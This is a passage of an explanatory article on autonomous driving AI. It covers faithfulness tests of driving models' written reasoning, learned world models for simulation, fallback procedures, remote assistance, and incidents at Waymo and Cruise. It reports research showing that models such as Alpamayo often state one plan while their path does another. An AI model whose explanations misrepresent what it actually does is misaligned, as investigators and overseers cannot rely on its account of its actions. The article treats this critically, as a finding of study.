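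The language model probably did not cause most of the disagreement by misreading the explanations. It classified reworded actions correctly 95% of the time, and also accepting its second-best reading raised agreement only slightly for most driving models. In one scene, a driving model wrote that the right side of its lane was closed and that it would slow down and steer slightly left, but its path continued straight at the same speed.

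For eight of the ten models, the stated plan scored higher on average than the path the model produced. Wagner and colleagues conclude that these models have a good planner but a bad decoder. Part of the improvement may instead come from their simple car model, which they tuned on expert drives from the same dataset, so it tends to produce smooth paths at realistic speeds. General-purpose models have to write a path as a list of coordinates, and some of the robot models often copied the car's past path. Molmo2-ER, one of the models that did this, gained the most from the stated plan. Its explanations may have been useful, but almost any sensible way of drawing a path would have improved its score.

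For the two Alpamayo models, the stated plan scored about 0.4 points lower than the actual path. This does not prove that their explanations were wrong, because the translation from actions to a path loses a good deal of detail. Even the expert's own actions scored only 5.93 out of 10 when the researchers translated them through the same car model. A strong path decoder like Alpamayo's produces more detail that can be lost this way than a weak one does.

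### What happens when the explanation is removed or changed

Wagner and colleagues also stopped four driving models from using their reasoning. The path score rose from 4.69 to 4.81 for Alpamayo 1.5, from 5.06 to 5.10 for Alpamayo 2 and from 3.13 to 3.30 for AutoVLA. It fell from 3.91 to 3.85 for OneVL, which plans from hidden reasoning signals and produces the readable text separately. When they made the Alpamayo models write nonsense, the paths became only moderately worse.

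So Alpamayo 2 must have outscored the older models for a reason other than using its explanation while driving, such as more driving data, a better path decoder or what Cosmos-Reason had already learned from images and text. In the last case, knowledge from outside the driving data would still be helping, but through the model's internal signals rather than its explanation.

Removing the explanation is a weak test if the text only repeats what the image signals already contain. In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) therefore changed what the explanations said, for example replacing "nudge left" with "nudge right", and measured how far the planned path moved on average. They subtracted the movement caused by a harmless rewording, so a slightly negative number means no detectable effect.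 For comparison, they blanked out the cameras.

| Model | Explanation deleted | Decision changed | Cameras blanked |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 0.67 m | 0.26 m | 2.58 m |
| Orion | 0.18 m | −0.02 m | 2.41 m |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 0.22 m | 0.48 m | 3.24 m |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 0.01 m | 0.64 m | 3.28 m |

AutoVLA and Orion reacted more when the text was removed than when its meaning was changed. Alpamayo 1.5 hardly reacted when the explanation was removed, but a contradictory one moved its path by 0.64 metres on average and by about 2.1 metres at the end. Its reinforcement learning, which *VLADriveBench* (2026) describes as aligning the reasoning with the action, may have made it more sensitive to meaning. The contradictory explanation still had only about a fifth of the effect of blanking the cameras. If Alpamayo 1.5 wrote that a child might follow the ball, the words could influence the path,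 but these results don't show that the car would slow down enough.

Manalu and colleagues also checked whether the models' unedited paths matched the directions given in their explanations. When Alpamayo 1.5's explanation described a move left or right, its path ended on that side in 71 of 155 scenes, about the rate expected by chance. AutoVLA's path did so in 66 of 74 scenes on the same dataset. The measure may understate Alpamayo's consistency, because a car that moves left around a parked van and then returns to its lane can end up on either side of its original line of travel, especially on a bend. AutoVLA's explanations may more often refer to full turns, which are easier to check this way.

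In a further test, the team took objects that the model had given as reasons for its actions and edited them out of the camera images. The new explanations consistently omitted those objects, so the text depends on what the cameras show. But the new path did not always match the new explanation. In one scene, Alpamayo 1.5 first wrote that it would move right because of a stopped truck. With the truck removed, it wrote that it would move left because of another vehicle, but its path stayed almost the same.

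An accident investigator therefore cannot rely on such an explanation to show why the car acted as it did. Wagner and colleagues suggest making the explanation control the car, with a conventional program turning each stated action into a path. This would guarantee that the car takes the stated action, but it would also have lowered Alpamayo's driving score.

### Whether reasoning helps during training

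Learning to write explanations may improve a model even if it barely uses them on the road. For example, to explain that a driver stopped for a pedestrian at a crossing, the model has to represent the pedestrian and the crossing internally, and the path decoder can use those representations too.

Kim and colleagues found some support for this idea in Alpamayo 1.5. They estimated how much each part of the vision-language model contributes to explanations and to paths. In the first 22 of its 36 layers, the same parts tended to matter for both, but in the later layers different parts mattered for each. Training on explanations could therefore improve early layers that the path decoder also needs, though this overlap does not prove that the explanations improved the paths.

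In NVIDIA's more direct experiments, models trained with explanations planned better than those trained without them. Rewarding the explanation and its agreement with the path reduced the path error by 9.4%. In the first comparison, however, the better model also wrote explanations during the test, so the result combines any benefit of training on explanations with any benefit of writing them while driving.

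Some evidence also weighs against a large benefit. Manalu and colleagues describe a study in which Song and others trained driving models with and without written reasoning and found that planning could remain strong without it. Song and others suggest that the reasoning is a by-product of planning rather than a cause of it.

A clearer test would be to train two otherwise identical models, one with explanations and one without, and then have both drive without writing anything. If the model trained with explanations still drove better, the explanations must have helped during training. If they add knowledge that driving recordings lack, the difference should be largest for events like the ball.

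### Whether the models use what they see

A path can also look good when the model makes little use of its cameras. *Does Visual Information Play a Decisive Role in Vision-Language-Action Model Driving Behavior?* (He, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested Impromptu-VLA, a driving model with 3 billion parameters that receives one front image and a text description of the car's motion over the past three seconds.

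In an open-loop test on nuScenes, removing the image raised the average path error by only 7.1%, from 0.311 to 0.333 metres. The model could probably still rely on the car's recent motion, the shortcut that de Haan and colleagues described.

The image mattered more in NeuroNCAP, a closed-loop simulator that puts the car on course for a collision. Removing the image lowered the safety score by 14.6%, from 1.555 to 1.328. In one scene with a stationary car ahead, the model slowed down with the image but drove on without it.

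But Impromptu-VLA drove badly even with normal images, colliding in 76.6% of runs, compared with 79.3% without them. Some of the other results are hard to explain. Reducing the image's resolution by 90% lowered the safety score by 31.5%, more than removing the image did, while shuffling large blocks of the image signals raised it by 8%. He and colleagues suggest that the shuffling may have made the model more cautious. The results are good evidence that open-loop scores can hide a lack of visual understanding, but they reveal little about how much other models rely on their cameras. Blanking Alpamayo 1.5's cameras moved the end of its path by more than nine metres on average, so that model clearly does use them.

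KITScenes is also an open-loop test, although its several reference paths make it fairer than a comparison with one recorded drive. Wagner and colleagues compared its score with closed-loop results for SimLingo in the CARLA simulator and found a correlation of 0.59. The usual measure, distance from an expert's path, had a correlation of −0.45, which is negative because a larger distance means worse driving. Squaring these correlations shows that the KITScenes score accounts for about 35% of the variation in closed-loop scores, and distance for about 20%. A model with a better KITScenes score will therefore often drive better in closed loop, but most of the variation remains unexplained.

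## Learned world models and simulated events

A world model predicts what will happen if the car takes a given action, such as what the street will look like in two seconds if the car keeps its speed or slows down. A reasoning driving model can produce an explanation and a path from a scene without predicting these outcomes. Developers use world models to compare the predicted outcomes of different actions and choose among them, and to generate events that their cars have rarely or never recorded.

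### Predicting the next state

A world model estimates p(s′ | s, a), the probability of each possible next state s′ of a scene, given its current state s and an action a. Feeding a predicted state back in as the current state extends the forecast by another step.

Suppose a ball has just rolled into the road. The car could run the model many times with "keep 30 mph" as the action and many times with "slow to 20 mph". If a child runs out in one forecast in a thousand, the expected harm of staying at 30 mph far outweighs the delay from slowing down, so the car slows down without any rule about balls. If no forecast contains a child, the car stays at 30 mph.

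AlphaGo Zero could compute the exact result of each move from the rules of Go, and Gigaflow's programmers wrote their simulator by hand. A learned world model is trained on recordings to predict what comes next. It can therefore cover far more of what happens on a street than a programmer could write down, but its predictions can be wrong.

### Predicting pixels or features

A world model can predict the next state as a picture, with a value for every pixel, or as a list of features that a network computes from a picture. Yann LeCun, for many years Meta's chief AI scientist, argues for features because nobody can forecast how each leaf on a tree will move, and it rarely matters. A model that has to output every pixel still uses capacity on the leaves, while a model that predicts features can leave them out and use that capacity for things it can predict, such as the path of a moving object.

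LeCun's proposed design is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, trained a large version on more than a million hours of internet video:

1. The computer hides parts of a video clip.
2. An encoder E turns the visible part x into features.
3. A predictor P estimates the features of the hidden parts.
4. A second encoder Ē, whose weights are a slowly moving average of the first one's, computes the features of the full clip y.
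5. Training adjusts E and P to reduce the gap ‖P(E(x)) − Ē(y)‖₁, the sum of the absolute differences, over the hidden parts.

The encoders could make prediction trivial by giving every video the same features. To prevent this, training never adjusts the second encoder directly to reduce the prediction error.

This first stage involves no actions. The researchers then froze the encoder and trained a new predictor on less than 62 hours of video of a robot arm, together with the arm's movements. To plan, the robot receives a photograph of the goal and looks for the actions that minimise

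‖P(a₁, …, a_T; s, z) − z_goal‖₁

where s is the arm's position, z holds the features of the current camera image and z_goal those of the photograph. The program tries random action sequences, keeps the best, draws new ones close to them and repeats this several times. The robot carries out only the first action before planning again. Arms in two laboratories that were absent from the training data picked up objects and put them down elsewhere, so a learned world model can support planning in an unfamiliar place.

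Driving is harder, partly because a photograph can show where a cup should end up but not that a car must reach its destination without hurting anyone. Planning is also slow. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026) reports about 16 seconds per action for V-JEPA 2, compared with about four minutes for a comparable planner that generates pixels. A car at 30 mph travels about 215 metres in 16 seconds.

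Later work keeps the basic design. *RoboJEPA* (2026) also plans on top of a frozen V-JEPA encoder, and *AD-E2E-JEPA* (2026) applies the architecture to end-to-end driving. In experiments in *A Generalization Theory for JEPA-Based World Models* (2026), predicting features was more robust than predicting the raw input when observations were unpredictable, which supports LeCun's argument. *Value-guided action planning with JEPA world models* (2026) calls earlier planning results promising but still limited.

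An encoder's freedom to ignore details could be a disadvantage on a residential street. Training keeps the details that help prediction on average, and a small ball at the edge of the picture seldom affects anything else in a video, so the encoder might discard it along with the leaves.

### The systems built for driving

A driving model that expects camera images cannot use another network's features, so testing it with a world model requires one that generates images. In 2023, the British company Wayve announced GAIA-1, an early world model for driving that generates video. Wayve (2023) presented GAIA-1's ability to predict the future as a step towards cars that can adapt to a complex world. The announcement also quotes LeCun, an investor in Wayve, as a long-standing advocate of world models.

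*GAIA-2* (2025) generates matching video for several cameras, in British, American and German settings, and lets engineers specify the scene. Wayve launched GAIA-3 in December 2025 to test its driving software, as James (2025) reported in *Wayve's GAIA-3 generative world model now available for autonomous driving validation*. GAIA-3 has 15 billion parameters, about twice as many as GAIA-2, and was trained on about ten times as much data, according to EVMagz. The DriveSafeSim project is examining whether such models are good enough for formal safety evaluation.

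Wayve's announcement of GAIA-2, reproduced in Automotive World, illustrates why companies want to simulate crashes. American drivers crash about once every 535,000 miles, and 0.064% of crashes involve hitting a tree. That is about one tree crash every 836 million miles, roughly three times the distance Waymo's fleet had driven without a human driver by the end of June 2026.

NVIDIA's Cosmos is a family of general video models that other developers can adapt. *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026) presents a version that NVIDIA trained further on about 21,500 hours of driving from 15 countries. With one camera, this version generates 68 frames a second on a single high-end processor, fast enough to respond to a driving model in real time.

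Waymo (2026) introduced its own World Model in February. It builds on Genie 3, a general world model from Google DeepMind, and generates lidar data as well as camera images. Engineers can change the car's route, rearrange the road and the traffic, or describe a scene in words. They can also convert an ordinary dashcam video into what a Waymo car's sensors would have recorded. The company's examples include a tornado, an elephant, a flooded cul-de-sac with floating furniture, and a pedestrian dressed as a T-rex. Waymo gives no figures for how accurate these scenes are or how much they improve its cars' driving.

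### Producing a scene no car has recorded

NVIDIA describes the process for OmniDreams in detail:

1. Engineers start with one picture of a street. They can edit it, for instance by adding an uncommon animal, and write a text prompt that sets the weather and time of day.
2. The simulator draws a simplified view of the scene, with lines for the lanes and boxes for the road users.
3. Starting from random noise, the network generates a few frames of video that fit this view, the prompt and the earlier frames.
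4. A driving model, such as Alpamayo, receives the frames and plans a path.
5. The simulator moves the car along the path and redraws the simplified view, and the loop returns to step 3.

The network can generate an elephant in a suburb without a recording of one, because its general training covered a huge variety of video and its driving data covered suburbs. Waymo makes the same argument for Genie 3. But without a recording, there is nothing to compare the result with, so an error in the simulated lidar data for a tornado, for example, would be hard to notice.

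When NVIDIA added an animal to the first picture, the animal often moved oddly or became distorted, because the simplified view contained no box for it and so contradicted the picture. NVIDIA therefore trained another version of the network with the boxes of moving objects randomly removed, so it had to continue their movement from the earlier frames. The published pictures look plausible, but NVIDIA did not measure whether the animals move as real ones do.

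In the standard version, the boxes determine where everyone goes. To test how a car responds to the ball in the road, an engineer would have to draw a moving box for the child and decide when it leaves the gap between the parked cars. The network would add the clothes, the legs and the shadow. The resulting video could be a good test of whether the car slows down, but it would provide no evidence that the network would predict a child following a ball.

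OmniDreams also generates its four-camera video in blocks of about half a second, and the simulator fixes everyone's movements at the start of each block. A car at 30 mph travels seven metres in that time, so the simulator is poorly suited to testing split-second reactions.

NVIDIA tested OmniDreams by running four driving policies on 501 scenes in both OmniDreams and NuRec, a simulator that reconstructs recorded streets. The policies ranked in the same order in both. NVIDIA overstates this result when it calls it direct evidence that OmniDreams is a faithful stand-in for the real world. Three of the four policies were Alpamayo 1.5 with four, two or one of its cameras, which made the order easy to get right. The comparison was also with another simulator rather than real driving, and NVIDIA counted incidents only when the car was within four metres of its recorded path.

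OmniDreams has an advantage further from that path, where NuRec's pictures quickly deteriorate. But OmniDreams's pictures also get worse over time. NVIDIA measured the statistical difference between generated and real videos and found that it rose from 95.5 in the first five seconds of a 20-second run to 268.4 in the last five.

A generated scene may also lack what the engineer asked for. *M4World* (Cheng, Ye and colleagues, 2026) presents a driving world model that accepts a written description and a picture of each object. A vision-language model judged that 59.1% of the generated objects matched their descriptions, compared with 11.6% for an earlier system. The vision-language model judged that only 75.4% of the objects in real videos matched, so some of the apparent failures are probably errors in its judgments.

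### Training on generated data

The largest reported fall in collisions comes from *OpenLongTail* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026). Its system takes a front-camera video of a real event and generates the views that side and rear cameras would have recorded. Alpamayo-R1 uses four views in these tests, so the generated views make it possible to train the model on single-camera recordings, such as dashcam footage.

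The researchers trained copies of Alpamayo-R1 on different mixtures of data and tested them in the AlpaSim simulator on long-tail events, including ones with work zones, complex intersections, cyclists and uncommon vehicles. The table gives the average results.

| Data added to Alpamayo-R1's training | Driving score, out of 1 | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.534 | 58.8% |
| 10,000 randomly chosen drives | 0.716 | 11.1% |
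| Random drives and NVIDIA's rare events, real side views | 0.764 | 0% |
| Random drives and NVIDIA's rare events, generated side views | 0.748 | 0% |
| Random drives and rare events from NVIDIA and Waymo, real side views | 0.736 | 5.6% |
| Random drives and rare events from NVIDIA and Waymo, generated side views | 0.748 | 5.6% |

Alpamayo 1.5, without any extra training, collided in 61.1% of cases.

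About four-fifths of the fall from 58.8% to zero came from the randomly chosen drives, and the rare events accounted for the remaining 11.1 percentage points. Real side views worked just as well as generated ones, so the improvement didn't depend on the views being generated. The useful finding is that generated views can replace missing cameras with little loss in performance.

The test also seems to have been small. The paper describes 53 events with two runs each, but the collision rates of 11.1% and 5.6% match two collisions and one collision in 18 cases. If there were 18 independent cases, a model with no collisions in the test could still have a true collision rate of up to about 15%, with 95% confidence.

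Adding Waymo's rare events did not reduce collisions further. The remaining collisions were at complex intersections. For these, NVIDIA's data include 62 examples of a worker or police officer directing traffic, while Waymo's include none. Liu and colleagues conclude that extra data help most when they resemble the situations in the test. Their method is therefore more promising for known kinds of rare event than for unknown ones. It could help with the ball example if dashcam owners have recorded enough children chasing balls.

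*M4World* tests whether generated video can help a car detect a rare object, in this case a truck carrying large trees. The branches almost completely hide the truck from behind, and the researchers found fewer than five clips of such trucks in hundreds of thousands of hours of recordings. They adapted their world model by training a small set of additional weights on these clips, mixed equally with ordinary driving footage so that the model could still generate other scenes. They then generated 500 ten-second clips of tree-hauling trucks and added them to 50,000 real clips to train an object detector.

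The detector's recall, the share of labelled trucks it found, rose from 1.0% with ordinary data to 69.7%. Its accuracy on ordinary objects barely changed, from 66.7% to 66.8%.

It is less clear how much of the gain required a world model. The test had 99 labelled boxes, which probably show the same handful of trucks many times, since the recordings contained so few of them. Cheng and colleagues did not compare their method with repeating the few real clips during training. They also left closed-loop tests to future work, so they showed a gain in detection but did not show that a car would drive more safely.

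A world model can also become a driving policy. NVIDIA retrained OmniDreams to output a path and compared it with Alpamayo 1.5 in 574 AlpaSim scenes. The retrained model had a collision rate of 4.2%, compared with 6.9% for Alpamayo 1.5, and had 2 billion parameters instead of about 10 billion. Most of the improvement was in rear collisions, with a rate of 3.0% compared with 5.3%. The front collision rates were 0.9% and 1.0%, a difference of less than one scene. If the vehicles behind were repeating their recorded movements, as in NVIDIA's earlier AlpaSim tests, some rear collisions may have happened only because the car drove more slowly than the original driver.

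When it drives, this policy skips video generation and goes from camera images to a path in a single pass, so it also does not compare predicted outcomes. The result suggests that learning to predict video produces useful features for driving, which is a smaller benefit than being able to foresee events.

### Physical laws and the streets of Manhattan

A network could produce a convincing video of an elephant because it has learned general rules of movement, or because it can blend many similar clips. To distinguish these possibilities, *How Far Is Video Generation from World Model?* (Kang et al., 2024) tested video models trained on simple animations of moving, falling and colliding shapes. The researchers knew the exact laws behind the animations, so they could measure errors in the predicted motion.

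The models were very accurate at speeds and sizes within the range of their training data. Outside that range, their errors were about ten times larger, and bigger models and more data did not solve the problem. A model trained only on fast balls tended to speed the ball up when given the first frames of a slow one. If its training data also included mirrored videos, it sometimes sent the ball backwards. Another model, trained on red balls and blue squares, turned a blue ball into a blue square. The models seemed to copy the most similar training example, with colour counting more than shape in the match.

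New combinations of familiar objects gave better results. The researchers trained models on some combinations of objects and tested them on others. With six combinations in training, 67% of the generated videos looked physically wrong, compared with 10% when there were 60. This suggests that a driving world model is more likely to handle new arrangements of familiar things, such as a child and a ball, than speeds or movements outside its training range. But the models were fairly small and trained only on cartoons, so the results may not carry over to models trained on millions of hours of real video.

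*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa et al., 2024) found a similar weakness in models trained on turn-by-turn directions for taxi journeys in Manhattan. The models almost always proposed legal turns and reached the right destination. But the street map that the researchers reconstructed from those turns contained streets that do not exist, some with impossible directions or running over other streets. Forcing detours at 1% of the turns reduced one model's share of valid routes from nearly 100% to about two-thirds. Models trained on random wandering handled detours better than models trained only on efficient routes, probably because they had more practice at getting back from unusual places.

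A road closure forces a car to make the same kind of detour. These models used lists of turns instead of cameras, so we can infer little from the study about how well a modern driving system handles such a detour. The study does show that near-perfect predictions on ordinary journeys are poor evidence of a coherent map.

Newer models have made progress on some of these problems. In 2025, Garrido and colleagues tested an earlier V-JEPA model on pairs of videos, one of which showed something impossible, such as an object vanishing behind a screen. They used the model's prediction error as a measure of surprise. On the IntPhys test, the error was higher for the impossible video in 98% of pairs, while a model trained to predict pixels did little better than guessing. Later that year, most models tested on the more complex scenes of IntPhys 2 scored around 50%, the score expected from guessing,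 while people scored close to 100%.

Genie 3, the basis of Waymo's system, can draw an object correctly after the view turns away and back, according to *Waymo leverages Genie 3 to create a world model for self-driving cars*. Earlier models lost such objects almost at once. This is progress in keeping a scene consistent, but it does not show whether the model would predict motion correctly at an unfamiliar speed. Stanford HAI's *The World Model and Spatial Intelligence Era* concludes that no existing benchmark is adequate for judging world models in safety-critical uses.

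### What it would take to predict the child

A world model that slowed the car for the ball, without an engineer adding the child, would need at least four abilities.

Keeping track of hidden objects is the best established of these abilities. The IntPhys results and Genie 3's memory are both evidence of it, at least in simpler scenes. But a model cannot use its memory of a scene to track a child who has never been in view.

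The model would also have to infer causes. V-JEPA 2 learned how a robot's movements change what its camera sees, and its predictions were accurate enough for the robot to choose useful actions. Waymo uses its World Model for what-if questions, such as whether a car could safely have driven on instead of yielding. Both start with an action and predict its effects. With the ball, the model would have to start from a visible effect and infer a kick that the camera missed. None of these systems' published results test that.

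Predicting the child's run requires predicting what people intend to do. V-JEPA 2 made some progress on this in a test on cooking videos, where its five best guesses included the person's next action 39.7% of the time, a 44% relative improvement on the best earlier model. Those videos give more clues than a street scene in which the person is still out of sight. The driving simulators mostly avoid the problem because the boxes already specify where each person will go.

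Finally, the model's probabilities would have to be calibrated, so that events it gives a 1% chance happen about 1% of the time. *VJEPA* (2026) notes that existing JEPA world models are deterministic, so they make one prediction for each action. If a child follows one ball in 1,000, the most likely future contains no child, and a planner that considers only that future will not slow down. *VJEPA* proposes a version that predicts a range of futures, but according to *From Generation to Simulation*, researchers have so far verified this approach only in theory and in toy experiments.

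Video generators can produce different futures from different random noise. If the child appears in one in 1,000 of those futures, a car would need about 3,000 forecasts to have a 95% chance of seeing the child at least once, unless the model outputs the probability directly. Making a generator faster can also reduce its variety. *M4World* trains a quick network to imitate a slower one with a method that penalises producing implausible videos much more than leaving out plausible ones, which can eliminate rare outcomes. Cheng and colleagues add a second training term partly to counter this.

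Calibration for rare events is also hard to check. If a child follows one in 1,000 of the balls that roll into roads, measuring that rate to within 20% requires about 100 recordings of a child following a ball, and therefore recordings of about 100,000 balls rolling into roads.

### Choosing what to simulate

Until a model can do all this, someone has to request each event. A Waymo engineer had to think of the elephant before the World Model could generate one. Once an engineer has thought of the child and the ball, a world model can generate thousands of versions with different streets, light, parked cars and timing. Staging that many on a test track would take years. The engineer also has to include many scenes in which no child follows the ball, or the car may learn to expect a child far too often.

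Engineers can expand their list of events to simulate by using crash reports, dashcam videos and suggestions from a language model. Random variation may also produce a few events that nobody specified. However, the number of simulated miles is a poor measure of what the list is missing. Waymo's cars have driven billions of miles in simulation, but the company still paused its freeway rides in 2026 because of construction zones.

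## What a car does when it does not understand the scene

Engineers cannot simulate every event in advance, so a driverless car needs a fallback, a safe action to take when it cannot plan normally. The simplest is to slow down. This often works even when the software cannot interpret the scene, because a slow car can stop for almost anything its sensors detect.

### The duck and the broom

The best-known example comes from Chris Urmson, who led the Google project that became Waymo. In his 2015 talk *How a driverless car sees the road*, he described the car encountering a woman in an electric wheelchair who was chasing a duck around the road with a broom. The car almost certainly had no recording of a similar scene, but it slowed down and drove safely.

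The car needed only to detect that something was moving about in the road and slow down, which it could do without knowing why anyone would chase a duck. With the same braking and reaction time as in the ball example, a computer-driven car takes 15.5 metres and about 2.1 seconds to stop from 30 mph, but 2.3 metres and 0.8 seconds from 10 mph. A slower car therefore has to predict the duck's movements over a much shorter time, and a wrong prediction does less harm.

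The Fail2Drive tests support this, because the strongest models lost much less of their score when they had to slow or stop for something unfamiliar than when they had to steer around it.

The duck was an easy case in one respect, because the woman and the duck were in plain view. A car should also slow down for a ball, but a ball may not set off an alarm.

### From the alarm to the roadside

A typical fallback has four steps:

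1. An alarm goes off. A novelty score may have passed its threshold, or the planner may have found no acceptable path.
2. The car reduces its speed, which gives it more time to collect information.
3. It sends a request to a remote worker, who looks at the camera pictures and answers a question or suggests a path.
4. If that doesn't settle the matter, the car stops in a safe place. Engineers call the result a minimal risk condition.

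If the car still cannot continue, the company sends somebody to collect it. The order of the steps varies between companies. Motional's cars typically stop before they request help, while Waymo's software keeps making driving decisions as it waits for help and may resolve the problem before help arrives.

A driverless vehicle has to be able to stop safely even when nobody answers its request for help. Waymo classifies its system as Level 4 on the industry's scale of automation. The NTSB explains in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) that such a system must handle failures and stop safely by itself, though only within specified areas or conditions. Interiano (2026) writes in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* that if nobody answers a request from one of Aurora's driverless trucks, the truck should carry out a safe manoeuvre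 such as pulling off the freeway. A vehicle cannot always reach a safe place, however, and Waymo tells passengers that its cars may stop in the road if necessary.

### What remote workers can and cannot do

Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) describes how its workers help the cars. A worker can watch live video from the car's outside cameras, rewind it and view a 3D model of what the car has detected. If traffic cones stand in an unusual pattern, the car may send a question about which lane they close. The worker can also mark a lane as closed, request that the car use a particular lane or, in the hardest cases, draw a path for it. The car's software checks the suggestion before acting on it. In one example, the car delayed taking a suggested path because a cyclist was about to cross it.

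Early in 2026, seven companies described their remote operations in letters to the US senator Edward Markey. Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Waymo and Zoox wrote that their remote workers advise the vehicle but do not drive it. Tesla wrote that, as a last resort, its workers can take over a car that is stationary or moving at no more than 2 mph and drive it at up to 10 mph. Waymo also described a more limited tool that can make a stopped car creep forward at 2 mph to get it off a high-speed road. By February 2026, nobody had used it outside training.

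Remote workers cannot respond in time to help when a child runs after a ball. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), the signal from a car takes a median of 0.15 seconds to reach an American centre and 0.25 seconds to reach one in the Philippines. But the worker then has to look at the scene and respond, which brings the average wait to several seconds. The median precursor in PotentialRiskQA gave 1.63 seconds of warning. Waymo writes that requests for remote help are not meant for avoiding collisions in real time.

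*Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office based on the letters, treats the signal delay as a serious risk. When a worker is advising a slow or stationary car, a tenth of a second matters little, and the quality of the answer matters more. An incident in Austin, Texas, showed this on 12 January 2026. A Waymo car stopped correctly for a school bus that was picking up children, then sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A worker in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles passed the bus too, and nobody was hurt.

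Markey's office concludes that the incident casts doubt on the companies' assurance that their software would ignore dangerous advice. That doubt is reasonable, because although software can reject a path that leads into a cyclist it has detected, here it had asked for help with the fact it needed to judge the answer. Koopman, in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, argues that such workers are drivers in a real sense, even though they don't fully operate the car from a distance. The worker in the Austin incident never steered the car but set it moving with a one-word answer.

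Companies can reduce the need for remote help as they learn which situations are difficult for their cars. Motional reports that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote sessions in 2022 and now account for about 6%, because its cars have become better at driving round them. These are shares of all sessions, so they don't show how much the total fell.

### When most alarms are false

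Suppose one scene in 10,000 is novel, and a monitor flags 99% of novel scenes and 1% of ordinary ones. In a million scenes, it flags 99 of the 100 novel scenes and 9,999 of the 999,900 ordinary ones, so only about one in a hundred of its alarms is correct.

In general, if b is the share of scenes that are novel, s the share of those that the monitor catches and f its false-alarm rate, then

share of alarms that are right = s·b/(s·b + f·(1 − b))

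Catching the last 1% of novel scenes would barely change the result. Reducing the false-alarm rate has a large effect:

| False-alarm rate | False alarms per million scenes | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,999 | 1% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 9% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 50% |
| 0.001% | 10 | 91% |

For half of a monitor's alarms to be right, false alarms have to be about as rare as novel scenes. Elhafsi tested a monitor with a false-alarm rate of 22%, and Brusnicki tested one with a rate of about 3%.

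A monitor whose alarms are usually false can still be useful if the car's response does little harm. In the ball example, slowing down was worthwhile whenever the chance of a child was above one in a million. Suppose that one alarm in 100 is for a novel scene, and that one novel scene in 1,000 would lead to an equally serious accident. The chance of an accident after an alarm is then one in 100,000, ten times the threshold for slowing down. But if a full stop in traffic does 100 times as much harm as slowing down, the threshold for stopping is one in 10,000, and stopping for every alarm does more harm than good. This is a good reason for the car to slow down first and stop only if it still can't resolve the problem.

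Requests to remote workers also take up staff time. In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote workers on duty at any time for 3,000 cars. If all 3,000 cars were driving, each encountered a new scene every ten seconds, and 1% of scenes triggered a request, the workers would receive three requests a second. If each request took 20 seconds to answer, 60 of the 70 workers would be busy at any moment. If the request rate then doubled, the workers could answer only 3.5 of the six requests arriving each second, and the backlog would initially grow by 150 cars a minute.

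These rates are invented, and outsiders cannot replace them with real ones because all seven companies refused to disclose how often their workers intervene. Waymo does say that its cars resolve the vast majority of requests themselves before a worker answers, and that they may send a request even when they could confidently proceed. Such unnecessary requests do little harm unless the car has to wait for the answer.

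### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and put out many of its traffic lights. Waymo had prepared its cars for this. They treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and that day they crossed more than 7,000 of them, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). In some cases, though, the software requests confirmation before it crosses. Waymo (2026), in a filing to California's utilities regulator, explains that the cars then wait until a worker responds. The filing gives most of the timeline:

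- Around noon, the first signals went dark. For several hours, the cars had no notable trouble with them.
- At about 3 pm, Waymo began calling cars back because some of its own facilities had lost power.
- At about 5 pm, requests rose far above their usual level. Answers slowed down, and some cars stood waiting at dark junctions.
- At about 5:55 pm, Waymo suspended its rides and hurried to park its cars or bring them back.

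Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes and drove on by themselves after over 96% of them. In the remaining cases, people had to retrieve the car. The total overstates the effect of the dark signals because it also includes stops for congestion and other ordinary causes.

*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday. One stationary Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent over two and a half hours on the phone, mostly on hold. The city warns that its records are incomplete and that the effects of the cars are hard to separate from those of the power cut.

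A dark traffic light is a familiar event with a known rule, but Waymo had not prepared for so many at once. A small team can support a large fleet when the cars need help at different times, but in a power cut hundreds of them have the same problem at once. The hotline meant to help emergency services move the cars was also overloaded.

The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith, writing for Stanford CIS, noticed that some robotaxis were also blocking others. Clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is hard if the remote workers handle each car separately.

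Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. It can also mark an area as blacked out so that cars there need less confirmation. These changes should help in the next power cut, but they would help less if an earthquake blocked streets with rubble, because the requests would not be about traffic lights. San Francisco wants regulators to require emergency plans from the companies and exercises to test them.

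### The Cruise collision

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. Cruise later published an investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, and the engineering consultancy Exponent analysed the technical errors. CarSifu's *How GM's Cruise robotaxi tech failures led it to drag pedestrian* summarises Exponent's findings:

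1. The robotaxi detected the first collision and slowed slightly, a fraction of a second before it hit the woman. Exponent concluded that it could not have predicted the accident.
2. She fell, and the lidar lost sight of most of her body. The car's left wheel ran over her before the car stopped.
3. The software misread the impact as a side collision.
4. Instead of staying where it was, the car drove on to get out of traffic. It dragged her about 6 metres at up to 12.4 km/h, or just under 8 mph.

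The woman's feet and lower legs were visible to a side camera the whole time. The software briefly detected the legs but did not classify or track them, as Electrek's *Here's what happened at Cruise after the pedestrian dragging incident* (2024) reports.

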